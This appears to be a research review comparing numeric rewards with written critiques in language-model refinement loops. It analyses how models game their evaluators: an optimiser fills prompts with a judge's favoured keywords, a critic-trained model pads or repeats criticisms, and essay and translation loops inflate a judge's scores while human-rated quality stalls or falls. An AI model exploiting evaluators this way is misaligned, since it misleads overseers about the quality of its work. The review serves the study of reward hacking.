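The usual argument for verbal feedback is that scores discard information. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two critiques, one of a correct but redundant answer and one of a compact answer full of typos. Both critiques might become a score of 0.8, although the answers need different edits. Luo and colleagues add that mixed or uncertain reactions have no natural score, and that scores from different tasks are hard to compare because praise is easier to earn on a simple sum than on a difficult program.

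Words can also locate a fault, name a broken requirement or suggest a repair, as Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much this can be worth. In their example, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, each from k options. A lock with four dials of ten digits gives a rough idea of the difference:

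| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Difficulty grows with | On the lock |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt is wrong | k^L | Up to 10,000 attempts |
| The position of the first mistake | kL | Up to about 40 attempts |
| The correction of the first mistake | L | Up to four corrections |
| The full solution | Constant | One demonstration |

The position of the first mistake is itself a number, though, so the advantage comes from the information in the feedback rather than from its being in words. The step scores in the Game of 24 prompt provide the same kind of information.

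The result also assumes unbiased feedback: on average, the true account of the task must fit the feedback at least as well as any false one. The pool critic breaks this assumption because its comments fit a task in which good summaries include vote counts whether or not the article has them. A learner that relied on the comments would adopt that false account faster than one that saw only scores.

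*Critique-GRPO* (2025) suggests that even minimal verbal feedback can help. Critiques enabled a score-trained model to correct some of its answers to problems it had failed in all four attempts, even when the critiques contained only a verdict of right or wrong.

### The case for numbers

A bare number contains no advice, good or bad. Stechly and colleagues tested how much advice matters by giving GPT-4 up to 15 rounds on four kinds of problem. In one version, GPT-4 checked and criticised its own solutions. In three others, an exact checker decided when to stop, and GPT-4 was told only that it was wrong, was told its first error, or tried again from the original prompt. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

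| Problem | One attempt (%) | Self-critique (%) | "Wrong" only (%) | First error (%) | 15 fresh attempts (%) | 25 fresh attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

On three of the four problems, naming the error helped almost no more than saying only that the answer was wrong, and fresh attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. Blocksworld was the exception, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

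GPT-4's criticism of its own answers was often inaccurate. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, it cited connections that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, it tended to suggest wrong solutions. It calculated that 81.6% of correct expressions equalled 24 but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes rejected a solution it had just worked out correctly.

A judge can be wrong too, but a wrong score doesn't specify a harmful edit as the pool critic's comments did. Scores are also convenient because a program can rank them, average them and stop at a threshold. They can also take much less computation to produce than long written feedback, about a thousandth as much in one of the mathematics experiments by Song, Moeini and colleagues.

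### Scores against words in the Game of 24

The main experiment in *Reward Is Enough* compares numeric and verbal loops on 100 Game of 24 puzzles. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and also scored each step by whether 24 was still within reach, so the numeric loop had no outside help. Self-Refine used GPT-4.1's written comments without scores. Reflexion used the scores to write its reflections. Only best-of-n had an exact checker to pick its answer. The loops ran for 50 attempts per puzzle.

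| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One short solution | 6 |
| Reflexion | 44 |
| Self-Refine | 47 |
| One long solution with retries | 47 |
| Best-of-n | 49 |
| Numeric loop, model chooses the instruction | 84 |
| Numeric loop, alternating instructions | 90 |

These figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct, so they don't measure how often a loop's final answer was right or whether the loop could recognise a correct answer. The gap is still large. Fifty rounds of Self-Refine did no better than one long response in which GPT-4.1 kept retrying.

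Song and colleagues then removed parts of the numeric loop. Performance dropped when they replaced every score with zero, and when they kept only the three latest attempts. Asking the model for something different each time, without scores, did much worse than the full method. The scores therefore seem to have mattered for GPT-4.1 on these tasks. However, zeros label every attempt a failure, including the good ones, so using them differs slightly from leaving scores out.

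### Writing, science and mathematics

In the creative-writing test, the model had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. GPT-4.1 scored coherence from 1 to 10 against a fixed reference text. After 50 rounds, a language-model judge from the AlpacaEval benchmark compared the numeric loop's texts with those from each of the other methods, with a correction for length. The numeric loop won 59.5% of comparisons with Reflexion, 78.4% with a single long response, 86.3% with Self-Refine and 93.8% with best-of-n.

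The last two results are odd. Self-Refine initially matched the numeric loop on the coherence score but lost heavily in the final comparison. Best-of-n, which submitted the highest-scoring of 50 drafts, did worse against the numeric loop than a single long response did. Choosing by coherence score may have favoured traits that counted against a response in the final comparison, though differences between the prompts could also explain this.

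The results are closer on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent carries out school science experiments and earns up to 100 points per task. GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 with the alternating numeric loop, 83 with Self-Refine, 75 with best-of-n and 74 with Reflexion. Both verbal methods had access to the scores here before generating feedback, so the experiment compares scores alone with scores plus verbal feedback.

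Song and colleagues write that their method beats the baselines on other models in all settings, but their results contain exceptions. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The writing column gives Self-Refine's win rate against the numeric loop, so 50 would be a tie.

| Model | HMMT, Self-Refine (%) | HMMT, numeric (%) | AIME, Self-Refine (%) | AIME, numeric (%) | Writing, Self-Refine (%) |
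|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.7 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 56.7 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 45.5 |
| Phi-4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

Self-Refine does better than the numeric loop on AIME with Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode and on writing with Phi-4, and the two tie on HMMT with Phi-4. They also tied on AIME, at 43.3%, when Song and colleagues halved the context window of ordinary Qwen3-32B to 16,000 tokens. Many of these gaps are small, since 3.3 points is one problem in 30. In the mathematics tests, the scores also came from a separate reward model, so the numeric loop had outside information that Self-Refine lacked. The numeric loop's large advantage in the Game of 24 doesn't seem to mean that numbers generally work better than words.

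### What else could explain the difference?

Besides its form of feedback, the numeric loop differed from the verbal ones in having an exploration instruction that asked for completely new solutions, which helps a lot when one success in 50 attempts is enough. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loop did about as well when Song and colleagues used only the exploitation instruction.

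The evaluator's task is a more serious confound. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 was prompted to check every step and returned four separate numbers for each attempt, whereas Self-Refine's critic wrote free-form comments. The result may therefore show that checking each step works better than general criticism, and a critic that wrote "24 is no longer possible after step three" might have done just as well.

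The loops also showed the model different histories. The numeric loop's prompt contained the raw attempts, while Reflexion passed on reflections about them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that raw attempts alone can account for most of the improvement. They ran a similar loop with Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems. In some runs they reversed the scores, so the worst attempts had the highest rewards. In others they made the scores random or left them out.

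The model still improved in every version, and the curves were nearly the same. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed scores, but much better than in fresh attempts with no history. Kwon and colleagues then gave six models fixed sets of past attempts on programming problems. Correct scores led to better results than random scores, reversed scores and fresh attempts in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

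Qwen mostly imitated the attempts it saw. The share of its programs that matched a stored attempt was 16.3% when the prompt included none of those attempts and 34.3% when it included them without scores. Marking every stored attempt as a failure reduced the matches only from 30.5% to about 27%.

Song, Moeini and colleagues have some evidence that models do process the scores. Attention heads control which earlier text a model draws on, and 29.1% of those they tested in Qwen3-32B responded to the reward labels, against 5% expected by chance. Kwon and colleagues agree that models process the scores but find the effect on behaviour small. They tested only small and mid-sized models, and not on the Game of 24, so GPT-4.1 may have used its step scores in a way that these models could not. Repeating the Game of 24 experiment with reversed scores would help show whether it did.

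Kwon and colleagues also replaced the ScienceWorld scores with four labels: "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Correct labels worked about as well as correct numbers, but reversed labels reduced performance more than reversed numbers did. The labels contained no more information than a four-point scale, so the model seems to have responded more strongly because the feedback was in words, which is useful only when the evaluator is right.

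### Why better results don't show less gaming

None of these comparisons shows which kind of feedback leads to less gaming. That would require both the evaluator's score and an independent measure of quality for the same outputs in every round. For example, a loop's quality could rise from 5 to 8 out of 10 and then fall to 7 while the evaluator's score kept rising. That loop could still finish with the best work, even if it had the widest gap between score and quality.

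The Game of 24 figures can't show such a fall. A puzzle counts as solved once any attempt solves it, even if every later attempt earns high step scores for wrong arithmetic. The writing test compares one method's final text with another's, not with its own earlier drafts. The judge in that test is also a language model, which may share the scoring model's biases. AlpacaEval's rankings can correlate with human rankings at up to 0.98, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy on texts that a model has spent 50 rounds adapting to a similar judge.

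In ScienceWorld, the same score guides the loop and measures its success, so the agent can't raise one without raising the other. But the score is only a proxy for doing the experiment. In one attempt at changing the state of water, the agent earned 66 points for focusing on the water in a toilet. It finished with 71 out of 100 without freezing, melting or boiling anything.

In another test, GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. After 200 rounds, the numeric loop reached 0.59, compared with 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. Song, Moeini and colleagues take this as evidence of learning from the reward. But the measure doesn't penalize extra words, so a longer abstract padded with likely terms could also score higher without being better.

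The Game of 24 runs would allow a more direct test for gaming, because each attempt has both GPT-4.1's step scores and an exact check of the answer. If the step scores kept rising after the share of correct answers had leveled off, the numeric loop would be gaming its evaluator. A matching test of Self-Refine would need GPT-4.1 to score the drafts, with the scores hidden from the generator.

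## Does replacing a number with words remove what can be gamed?

Replacing a number with words does not by itself remove what can be gamed. A loop that shows the generator comments instead of scores can still favour some outputs over others, so it can favour the wrong ones. One way of using praise leads to the same policy as training on a numeric reward. Using words does change how much the generator learns about the evaluator's judgement, which can help or hurt.

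### Where a verbal loop still ranks outputs

A score most often returns through the stopping rule. Self-Refine can end when the feedback contains a stop signal, in which case the user gets the first draft that satisfied the critic. Even if the critic writes only prose, the decision to stop sorts drafts into acceptable and unacceptable, which amounts to a score of 1 or 0.

Suppose a critic reads the old and new drafts and explains at length which is better, and a program keeps the winner. The explanation may help with the next revision, but the program uses only one bit of it, which is the critic's choice of draft.

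A model can also learn to write for praise. Luo and colleagues trained a model on tasks, outputs and written comments, so it learned which outputs tend to receive which comments. Users then prompt the model with the praise they want, such as a comment that the answer is correct and clearly explained, and it writes an output to match. The training objective contains no score, although Luo and colleagues chose which comments counted as praise using scores from the evaluator that wrote them.

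A verbal loop can avoid all of this. The critic comments, the generator revises a fixed number of times, and the user gets the last draft however the critic would judge it. The comments still influence the drafts, but nothing selects one draft over another.

### Measuring how far a policy moves

To compare praise with a reward, one needs a measure of the difference between two policies. The KL divergence of a new policy π from the original policy π₀ is

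$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability of an output under the new policy divided by its probability under the original, and the sum averages the logarithm of this fraction over the new policy's outputs. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the original policy gives two answers equally often and the new one gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

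Training on human preferences usually maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets how much extra reward justifies a given move. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best policy would give only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward were perfect. With the penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

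$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

### Why praise acts as a reward

Let c⁺ be a particular piece of praise and p(c⁺ | x, y) the probability that the critic gives it to output y. By Bayes' rule, the policy conditioned on this praise is

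$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,p(c^+ \mid x,y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,p(c^+ \mid x,y)$$

Here Z is the overall chance that an output of the original model earns the praise. Now suppose that somebody ignores Bayes' rule and sets up an ordinary reward problem, with the logarithm of the chance of praise as the reward and a penalty weight β of 1:

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

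Both terms are averages over the outputs of π, so they combine into the average of log(π₀p/π). The first equation says that π₀p equals Zπ⁺, which gives

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{Z\,\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^+)$$

Log Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so F is largest when π equals π⁺. Luo and colleagues prove this. Conditioning on praise therefore has the same solution as maximising a numeric reward, even though nobody writes the number down.

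Praise can still be a good signal despite the equivalence. If a critic praises every correct answer and no wrong one, conditioning on praise removes all the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. But the loop favors whatever the critic tends to praise, including answers it praises by mistake.

The same formula applies if the generator writes independent drafts until the critic praises one. The accepted draft then follows π⁺ exactly. Korbak and colleagues describe this procedure, known as rejection sampling, as another way to get the kind of policy that training with a KL penalty approximates.

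Training a model on its preferred outputs also pushes it towards higher reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model produces K outputs, somebody picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. As K grows, t rounds become equivalent to maximising r with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens as the loop continues. With K = 2, a single round can at most double an output's probability, which slows the process but doesn't change its direction.

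### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to factual questions are plain and correct, 30% are clear and correct, and 10% are confidently wrong. The critic favors clarity and confidence, and praises these answers with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, respectively.

Multiplying each share by its chance of praise gives 0.30, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 0.63. Dividing each product by 0.63 gives the new shares. Repeating the step t times is the same as multiplying each original share by the t-th power of its chance of praise, then rescaling so the shares add up to 1.

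| Rounds | Plain correct (%) | Clear correct (%) | Confidently wrong (%) | Expected praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 47.6 | 38.1 | 14.3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 55.8 | 33.5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 47.6 | 51.5 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 77.8 | 0.88 |

The share of correct answers falls from 90% to about 86% after one round, 66% after five and 22% after twenty, while expected praise rises from 0.63 to 0.88. This is gaming by the definition used so far, even though the critic never produced a score.

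The early rounds can still look like progress. If a reader values a clear correct answer at 1, a plain correct one at 0.5 and a wrong one at 0, average quality rises from 0.60 to 0.63 over the first three rounds, then falls to 0.22 by the twentieth. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with numeric reward models.

Expected praise never falls, because each round raises it by the variance in the outputs' chances of praise divided by the average chance. It stops rising only when all remaining outputs are equally likely to earn praise. Ferbach and colleagues prove that their loop eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward. Here those are the confidently wrong answers, although the critic is only slightly more likely to praise them (0.9) than the clear correct ones (0.8).

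Selection can produce the same result as twenty rounds without any training. Suppose a program asks the critic for twenty independent readings of each draft and accepts a draft only if all twenty are favourable. The accepted drafts have the distribution shown in the last row of the table, and the program needs about 64 drafts on average to find one.

The example is much simpler than real training. The probabilities are invented, and a real model has far more than three possible answers. Each round reaches the new policy exactly, whereas real training works from a limited sample. The critic's preferences stay fixed, but earlier turns of a conversation may influence a real critic, and people may correct it. Many training runs also mix in other data, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that adding original data in every round keeps the KL divergence from that data bounded.

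Luo and colleagues' repeated training is also less direct. It uses unfavourable comments as well as praise, so the model can learn when its attempts to earn praise fail. But with perfect training and a single fixed piece of praise, each round would still multiply each response's share by its chance of earning that praise.

Reweighting also changes only how often a model gives answers it could already give. The pool critic's feedback, by contrast, led the generator to invent a vote count that it might never have written otherwise, and a good comment can similarly lead to a correct answer that the model would almost never find alone. We can therefore infer little from the calculation about loops in which comments guide revisions and nothing selects among the drafts.

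### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares optimisation through weights, selection among outputs, and prompts by asking which policies each method can reach from the same starting point. The framework tracks the proxy gap, the amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy:

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

If the evaluator's error on every output, R̂ − R, lies within a range of width M, then

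$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{2}}$$

A policy that stays close to the original therefore can't have a much larger gap. In the praise example, a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The critic's errors run from −0.5 for plain correct answers to 0.9 for confidently wrong ones, so M is 1.4. After one round, the KL divergence is 0.03 and the gap has grown by 0.08, within the bound of 0.18. After twenty rounds, the divergence is 1.53 and the bound is 1.22, which is uninformative because no policy in the example could raise the gap by more than 1.17.

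The three methods differ in how easily people can control this distance. Weight training can penalise the KL divergence directly. For best-of-n selection, Wahi cites a bound by Beirami and colleagues (2025):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This bound allows a KL divergence of at most 1.84 for 16 drafts and 5.91 for 1,000, so it grows slowly but never levels off. Prompts have no comparable bound. Limiting the number of edits restricts changes to the text, but KL divergence measures changes in behaviour. One added line can change nearly every output, even if a page of other instructions changes very little. Verbal feedback within a conversation also acts through text in the prompt, so even a short comment may have a large effect.

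Even knowing how far each method can move from the original policy doesn't show which is most vulnerable. In Wahi's counterexample, the original policy makes three outputs equally likely. All have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1. One method can keep the original policy or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Another can keep it or move to about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first method can move much further, with a KL divergence of 0.280 against 0.013, but that move makes the overrated output less likely. Its largest possible gap between expected proxy reward and expected true reward is 1/3, at the original policy, compared with 0.4 for the second method.

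In a calculation with five outputs, restricting the set of policies helps only when it prevents them from fully exploiting the evaluator's error. Average true quality starts at 0.31. When the evaluator overrates two rare, poor outputs, flexible optimisation, which stands in for weight training, raises quality to 0.67 before it drops to 0.40. Selection raises it to 0.68 before it drops towards 0.10. A more restricted set of policies, which stands in for prompts, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the rare outputs. When the evaluator instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the restricted set ends at 0.04 with a proxy score of 0.87.

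These results are exact calculations, not experiments on language models, and Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts behave like the restricted set. If one method can reach every policy that another can, its worst possible gap is at least as large, so the two can be firmly ranked. But that ranking doesn't show which exploits a real search would find. Whether words are safer than numbers depends on which outputs the critic overrates and whether its comments make those outputs easier to find.

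### The case for words

The case for words is based on the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues propose as a general explanation of gaming. It has three parts. In compression, an evaluator loses information by reducing a complex goal to a simpler signal. In amplification, optimisation pressure makes the evaluator's rare mistakes common in the outputs. In co-adaptation, the model and its evaluator adjust to each other, sometimes settling on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

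Written feedback could compress a judgement less than a number does. Tayal and colleagues note that language can convey intent, preferences and causes. A comment such as "the reader needs to know why the council voted this way" gives the purpose of a change, which could steer a generator away from inventing a statistic that wouldn't serve it. A critique can also name several faults at once, which leaves no single number to raise. Making an answer longer might raise a score, but it won't fix a wrong date, a missing source or a confusing second paragraph.

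Part of this argument has experimental support. Wang and colleagues cite work in which feedback on individual passages improved training compared with one score for the whole response, and in which written critiques helped reward models rely less on surface features. They also describe separate ratings for different qualities and checklists written for each task. But most of these systems turn the richer evaluation back into a numeric reward. Their results show that a numeric reward can work better when it draws on more information, but not that a loop without numbers resists gaming.

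Words also let people choose which praise to ask for. In the worked example, suppose people ask for the comment "I checked the facts and they are right", and the critic gives it to 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. One round of conditioning on that comment would then raise the correct share from 90% to about 99%. The choice of praise therefore matters, but a numeric judge that checked the same facts equally well could produce the same improvement.

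Xu and colleagues prove that, by their measure of difficulty, learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from the reward if the feedback can distinguish any two accounts of the task that imply different rewards. It can also be much easier, as in the combination-lock example. Their agent did well at Battleship and Minesweeper using feedback without seeing the reward. But the proof is about how quickly a learner can find good actions when the feedback is unbiased, so it doesn't cover gaming, which starts from feedback that is wrong in a consistent direction.

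Luo and colleagues argue that their method avoids reward hacking because it matched the accuracy of numeric training while receiving lower scores from the evaluator. But they also show that conditioning on praise is equivalent to maximising a reward, so any protection must come from something else, such as the KL penalty, the choice of praise or the small number of rounds.

### The case against words

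Compression can happen both when a critic forms a judgement and when it reports it, and replacing a score with a paragraph helps only with the reporting. The pool critic never saw the article, so its comments couldn't show whether a figure was invented, however long they were. Wang and colleagues trace compression to limited model capacity, restricted context windows and pass-or-fail checking, and only the last concerns the form of the feedback. They also warn that a model trained on another model's judgements inherits its blind spots and can learn to produce what that other model favours.

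Wahi distinguishes proxies that omit a requirement from proxies that include it but assess it wrongly. Verbal feedback is well suited to fixing omissions, but it does much less to correct wrong assessments and may make them more persuasive.

A comment can also reveal what the critic favours, as the pool critic's did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt optimiser that identified which keywords a judge favoured when assessing explanations. It rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a block of those words. The judge's pass rate rose, but the system found defects no more precisely than before. This is good evidence that a language-model optimiser can detect an evaluator's preferences and produce text that matches them. Because the system also used a pass rate, this case doesn't show that written feedback exposes those preferences faster than scores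 alone would.

Tayal and colleagues warn that training a generator on full critiques can teach it to follow them even when they are wrong. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, random errors in the feedback average out over many rounds. But if the true account of a task fits the feedback worse than a false one does, by an amount Δ, their guarantee allows an extra loss of order √Δ in every round.

The evaluator's stated reasons also don't always explain its verdict. Wang and colleagues report that evaluators trained only to give correct scores can reach them through unsound reasoning. A generator that acted on those reasons might not improve, and a person who read them could misunderstand what the loop was rewarding. One response is to train the evaluator on its reasons as well as its scores, but this requires a way to grade the reasons.

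*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows how that can go wrong. The experiment trained an evaluator to write critiques like those of human reviewers. The reward was at first recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model's critique also contained. The model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised the reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. When the reward was F1, which also penalizes criticisms that match none of the human ones, the model raised it in long training runs by repeating identical criticisms, while a separate reward for outcomes fell. The researchers then instructed the program that compared the critiques to check for repetition first. Although the human feedback was in words, the training algorithm needed a measure of how well the model had matched it, and the model gamed that measure.

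## Does gaming appear when a model revises its work for a language-model critic?

Gaming can appear within a single conversation, without any training. In the clearest experiment, GPT-3.5 revised essays for a judge that was also GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays had got worse by the last version. But the revising model received written comments and scores together, so we can't tell from this experiment which caused the gap. Most of the gap disappeared when the judge read each essay without the earlier drafts.

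### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. In every round, the judge wrote comments and suggestions and gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and the essay overall. The author read the comments and scores and rewrote the essay. Each new version replaced the last regardless of its score, and the loop always ran for five rounds.

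The experiment also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge each received, either one or three, which made four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, there were 92 sequences and 460 revised essays for GPT-3.5, and the same numbers for GPT-4.

The human scores came from 23 freelance raters, all with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. Three of them rated each essay using the judge's rubric. To limit bias, no rater saw more than one essay from the same sequence. Pan, He and colleagues also ran an "offline" judge, which was the same model under the raters' conditions. It scored one essay at a time without the earlier drafts, and its scores never reached the author.

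### Where the gap came from

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. In later rounds the judge in the loop scored the essays much higher than the raters did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's held steady. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the raters' throughout.

The offline judge makes it possible to split the gap in two. Let S_loop be the score from the judge in the loop, S_fresh the offline judge's score for the same essay, and H the human score. Then

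$$S_{\text{loop}} - H = (S_{\text{loop}} - S_{\text{fresh}}) + (S_{\text{fresh}} - H)$$

The first bracket is what the history adds to the judge's score, and the second is the difference between the model's and the raters' scores for the essay alone. If the three scores were 8, 6.5 and 6.3, for example, the history would account for 1.5 points of the 1.7-point gap. For GPT-3.5 the second bracket was small, so nearly all of the gap came from the history. For most of the run, the gap grew because the judge's scores rose. The raters' scores fell only late in the run.

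This still counts as gaming, because the loop's target score went up and quality didn't. But it differs somewhat from the kind that Pan, He and colleagues propose, in which author and judge, being the same model, exploit the same shortcuts and converge on an essay that both misjudge. If the text itself exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 should have overrated it too, and it mostly didn't.

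### One essay in detail

One of the published GPT-3.5 sequences is about a student who leads a school choral-speaking team and finds that hardly anyone turns up to practise. The judge gave these scores:

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| First revision | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second revision | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Third revision | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

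The judge's first review asked for more depth and better organisation, and described the details as vague and lacking vivid sensory description. The first revision mostly changed the wording. The wind that "was howling so loudly" now "howled loudly", and the student's day contained no new events or sights. The judge nevertheless praised the vivid sensory descriptions and raised the score for details from 5 to 8.

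The comment also included a request for more on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author added two sentences at the end, the first of which begins "This experience shaped my understanding of leadership", and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The edit borrows the comment's wording, so a score of 7 alone could not have prompted it. The comment influenced the revision, whether or not a human reader would think the two sentences worth two points.

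The third revision is identical to the second, yet the score for details fell from 9 to 7. The judge's scores evidently vary by a couple of points even when the essay doesn't change, so averages over many sequences matter more than any single sequence.

### The role of shared context

With GPT-3.5, the gap depended on whether author and judge saw the same stretch of history:

| Author saw | Judge saw | Gap between judge and raters |
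|---|---|---|
| One round | One round | Clear |
| Three rounds | Three rounds | Largest |
| One round | Three rounds | Not statistically significant |
| Three rounds | One round | Not statistically significant |

The amount of text can't fully explain the gap. The gap was smaller when one role saw three rounds and the other saw one than when both saw one, even though the roles saw more text in total.

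It is hard to find a mechanism that fits all four rows. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that a long exchange weakens the effect of the instructions that keep the two roles apart, but the gap also appeared when both roles saw a single round. A judge that saw three rounds was not consistently generous across what the author saw, which counts against another possible explanation, that the judge gives credit for following its advice when it has the history to see this. Each row also had only 23 essays, so a real gap may have failed to reach significance. Shared context seems to have a real influence, but the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

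Later work with a newer model offers some support. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session that saw only the finished text scored 28.6%, significantly better than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session, although the two reviews also used different languages. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session was not statistically significant. That comparison leaves out one run whose records Song could not verify. Including it would have made the fresh session significantly better.

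Song's experiment measured missed errors rather than inflated scores. Song cites Tsui (2026) as a possible explanation for the difference. Tsui found that 14 open models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they did correct when the same mistakes came from outside, with an average blind spot of 64.5%.

### GPT-4 and the parts of the rubric

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. As judge, it gave higher scores than humans did in the middle rounds, but the human scores then rose as well. That looks more like lenient scoring of revisions that did improve the work than like gaming. It also suggests that better models game less, though two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend.

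With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters agreed that the essays kept improving on conventions. On depth, details and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. This fits the earlier finding that self-correction works best where answers are easy to check, as with a missing comma. Depth is harder to check because a model can easily mistake a more elaborate sentence for a deeper thought.

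### Self-bias over ten rounds

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) followed a similar gap for ten rounds. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A model translated a sentence and then listed its own errors, with the location, type and severity of each. The researchers scored the list by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to −25. The model then used the list to revise its translation, and the loop kept the revision only if it scored better. The model saw only the latest draft and feedback.

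Self-bias is the average amount by which a model's score for its own work exceeds the work's true quality, so it is the proxy gap g(π) under another name. For most of the experiment, "true quality" meant BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. As a check, one graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the first revision and 50 from round ten:

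| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student's scores did not measurably improve for any of the three. Yet the scores GPT-4 gave its own translations rose by about 6.5 points, more than the penalty for a major error.

In one example, the correct translation is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed diabetes. It called them "four healthy rats" in its first revision and "four non-diabetic rats" in its second. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while the score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, which means a perfect translation.

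In this design, the score was almost certain to rise because the loop kept a revision only when its score improved. Even if revisions never changed quality and the model's scoring errors were purely random, the best of eleven scores (the first draft and ten revisions) would be expected to lie about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. This is the winner's curse again, and it can occur without written feedback.

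Xu, Zhu and colleagues in effect tested this too. They had three open models write several independent translations, score them and keep the best, with no revision:

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeek-MoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Selection alone increased self-bias by 4 to 12 points. The ten-round result is therefore weak evidence about verbal feedback, even though the generator read a list of errors rather than a score. The essay experiment is stronger evidence because it had no selection.

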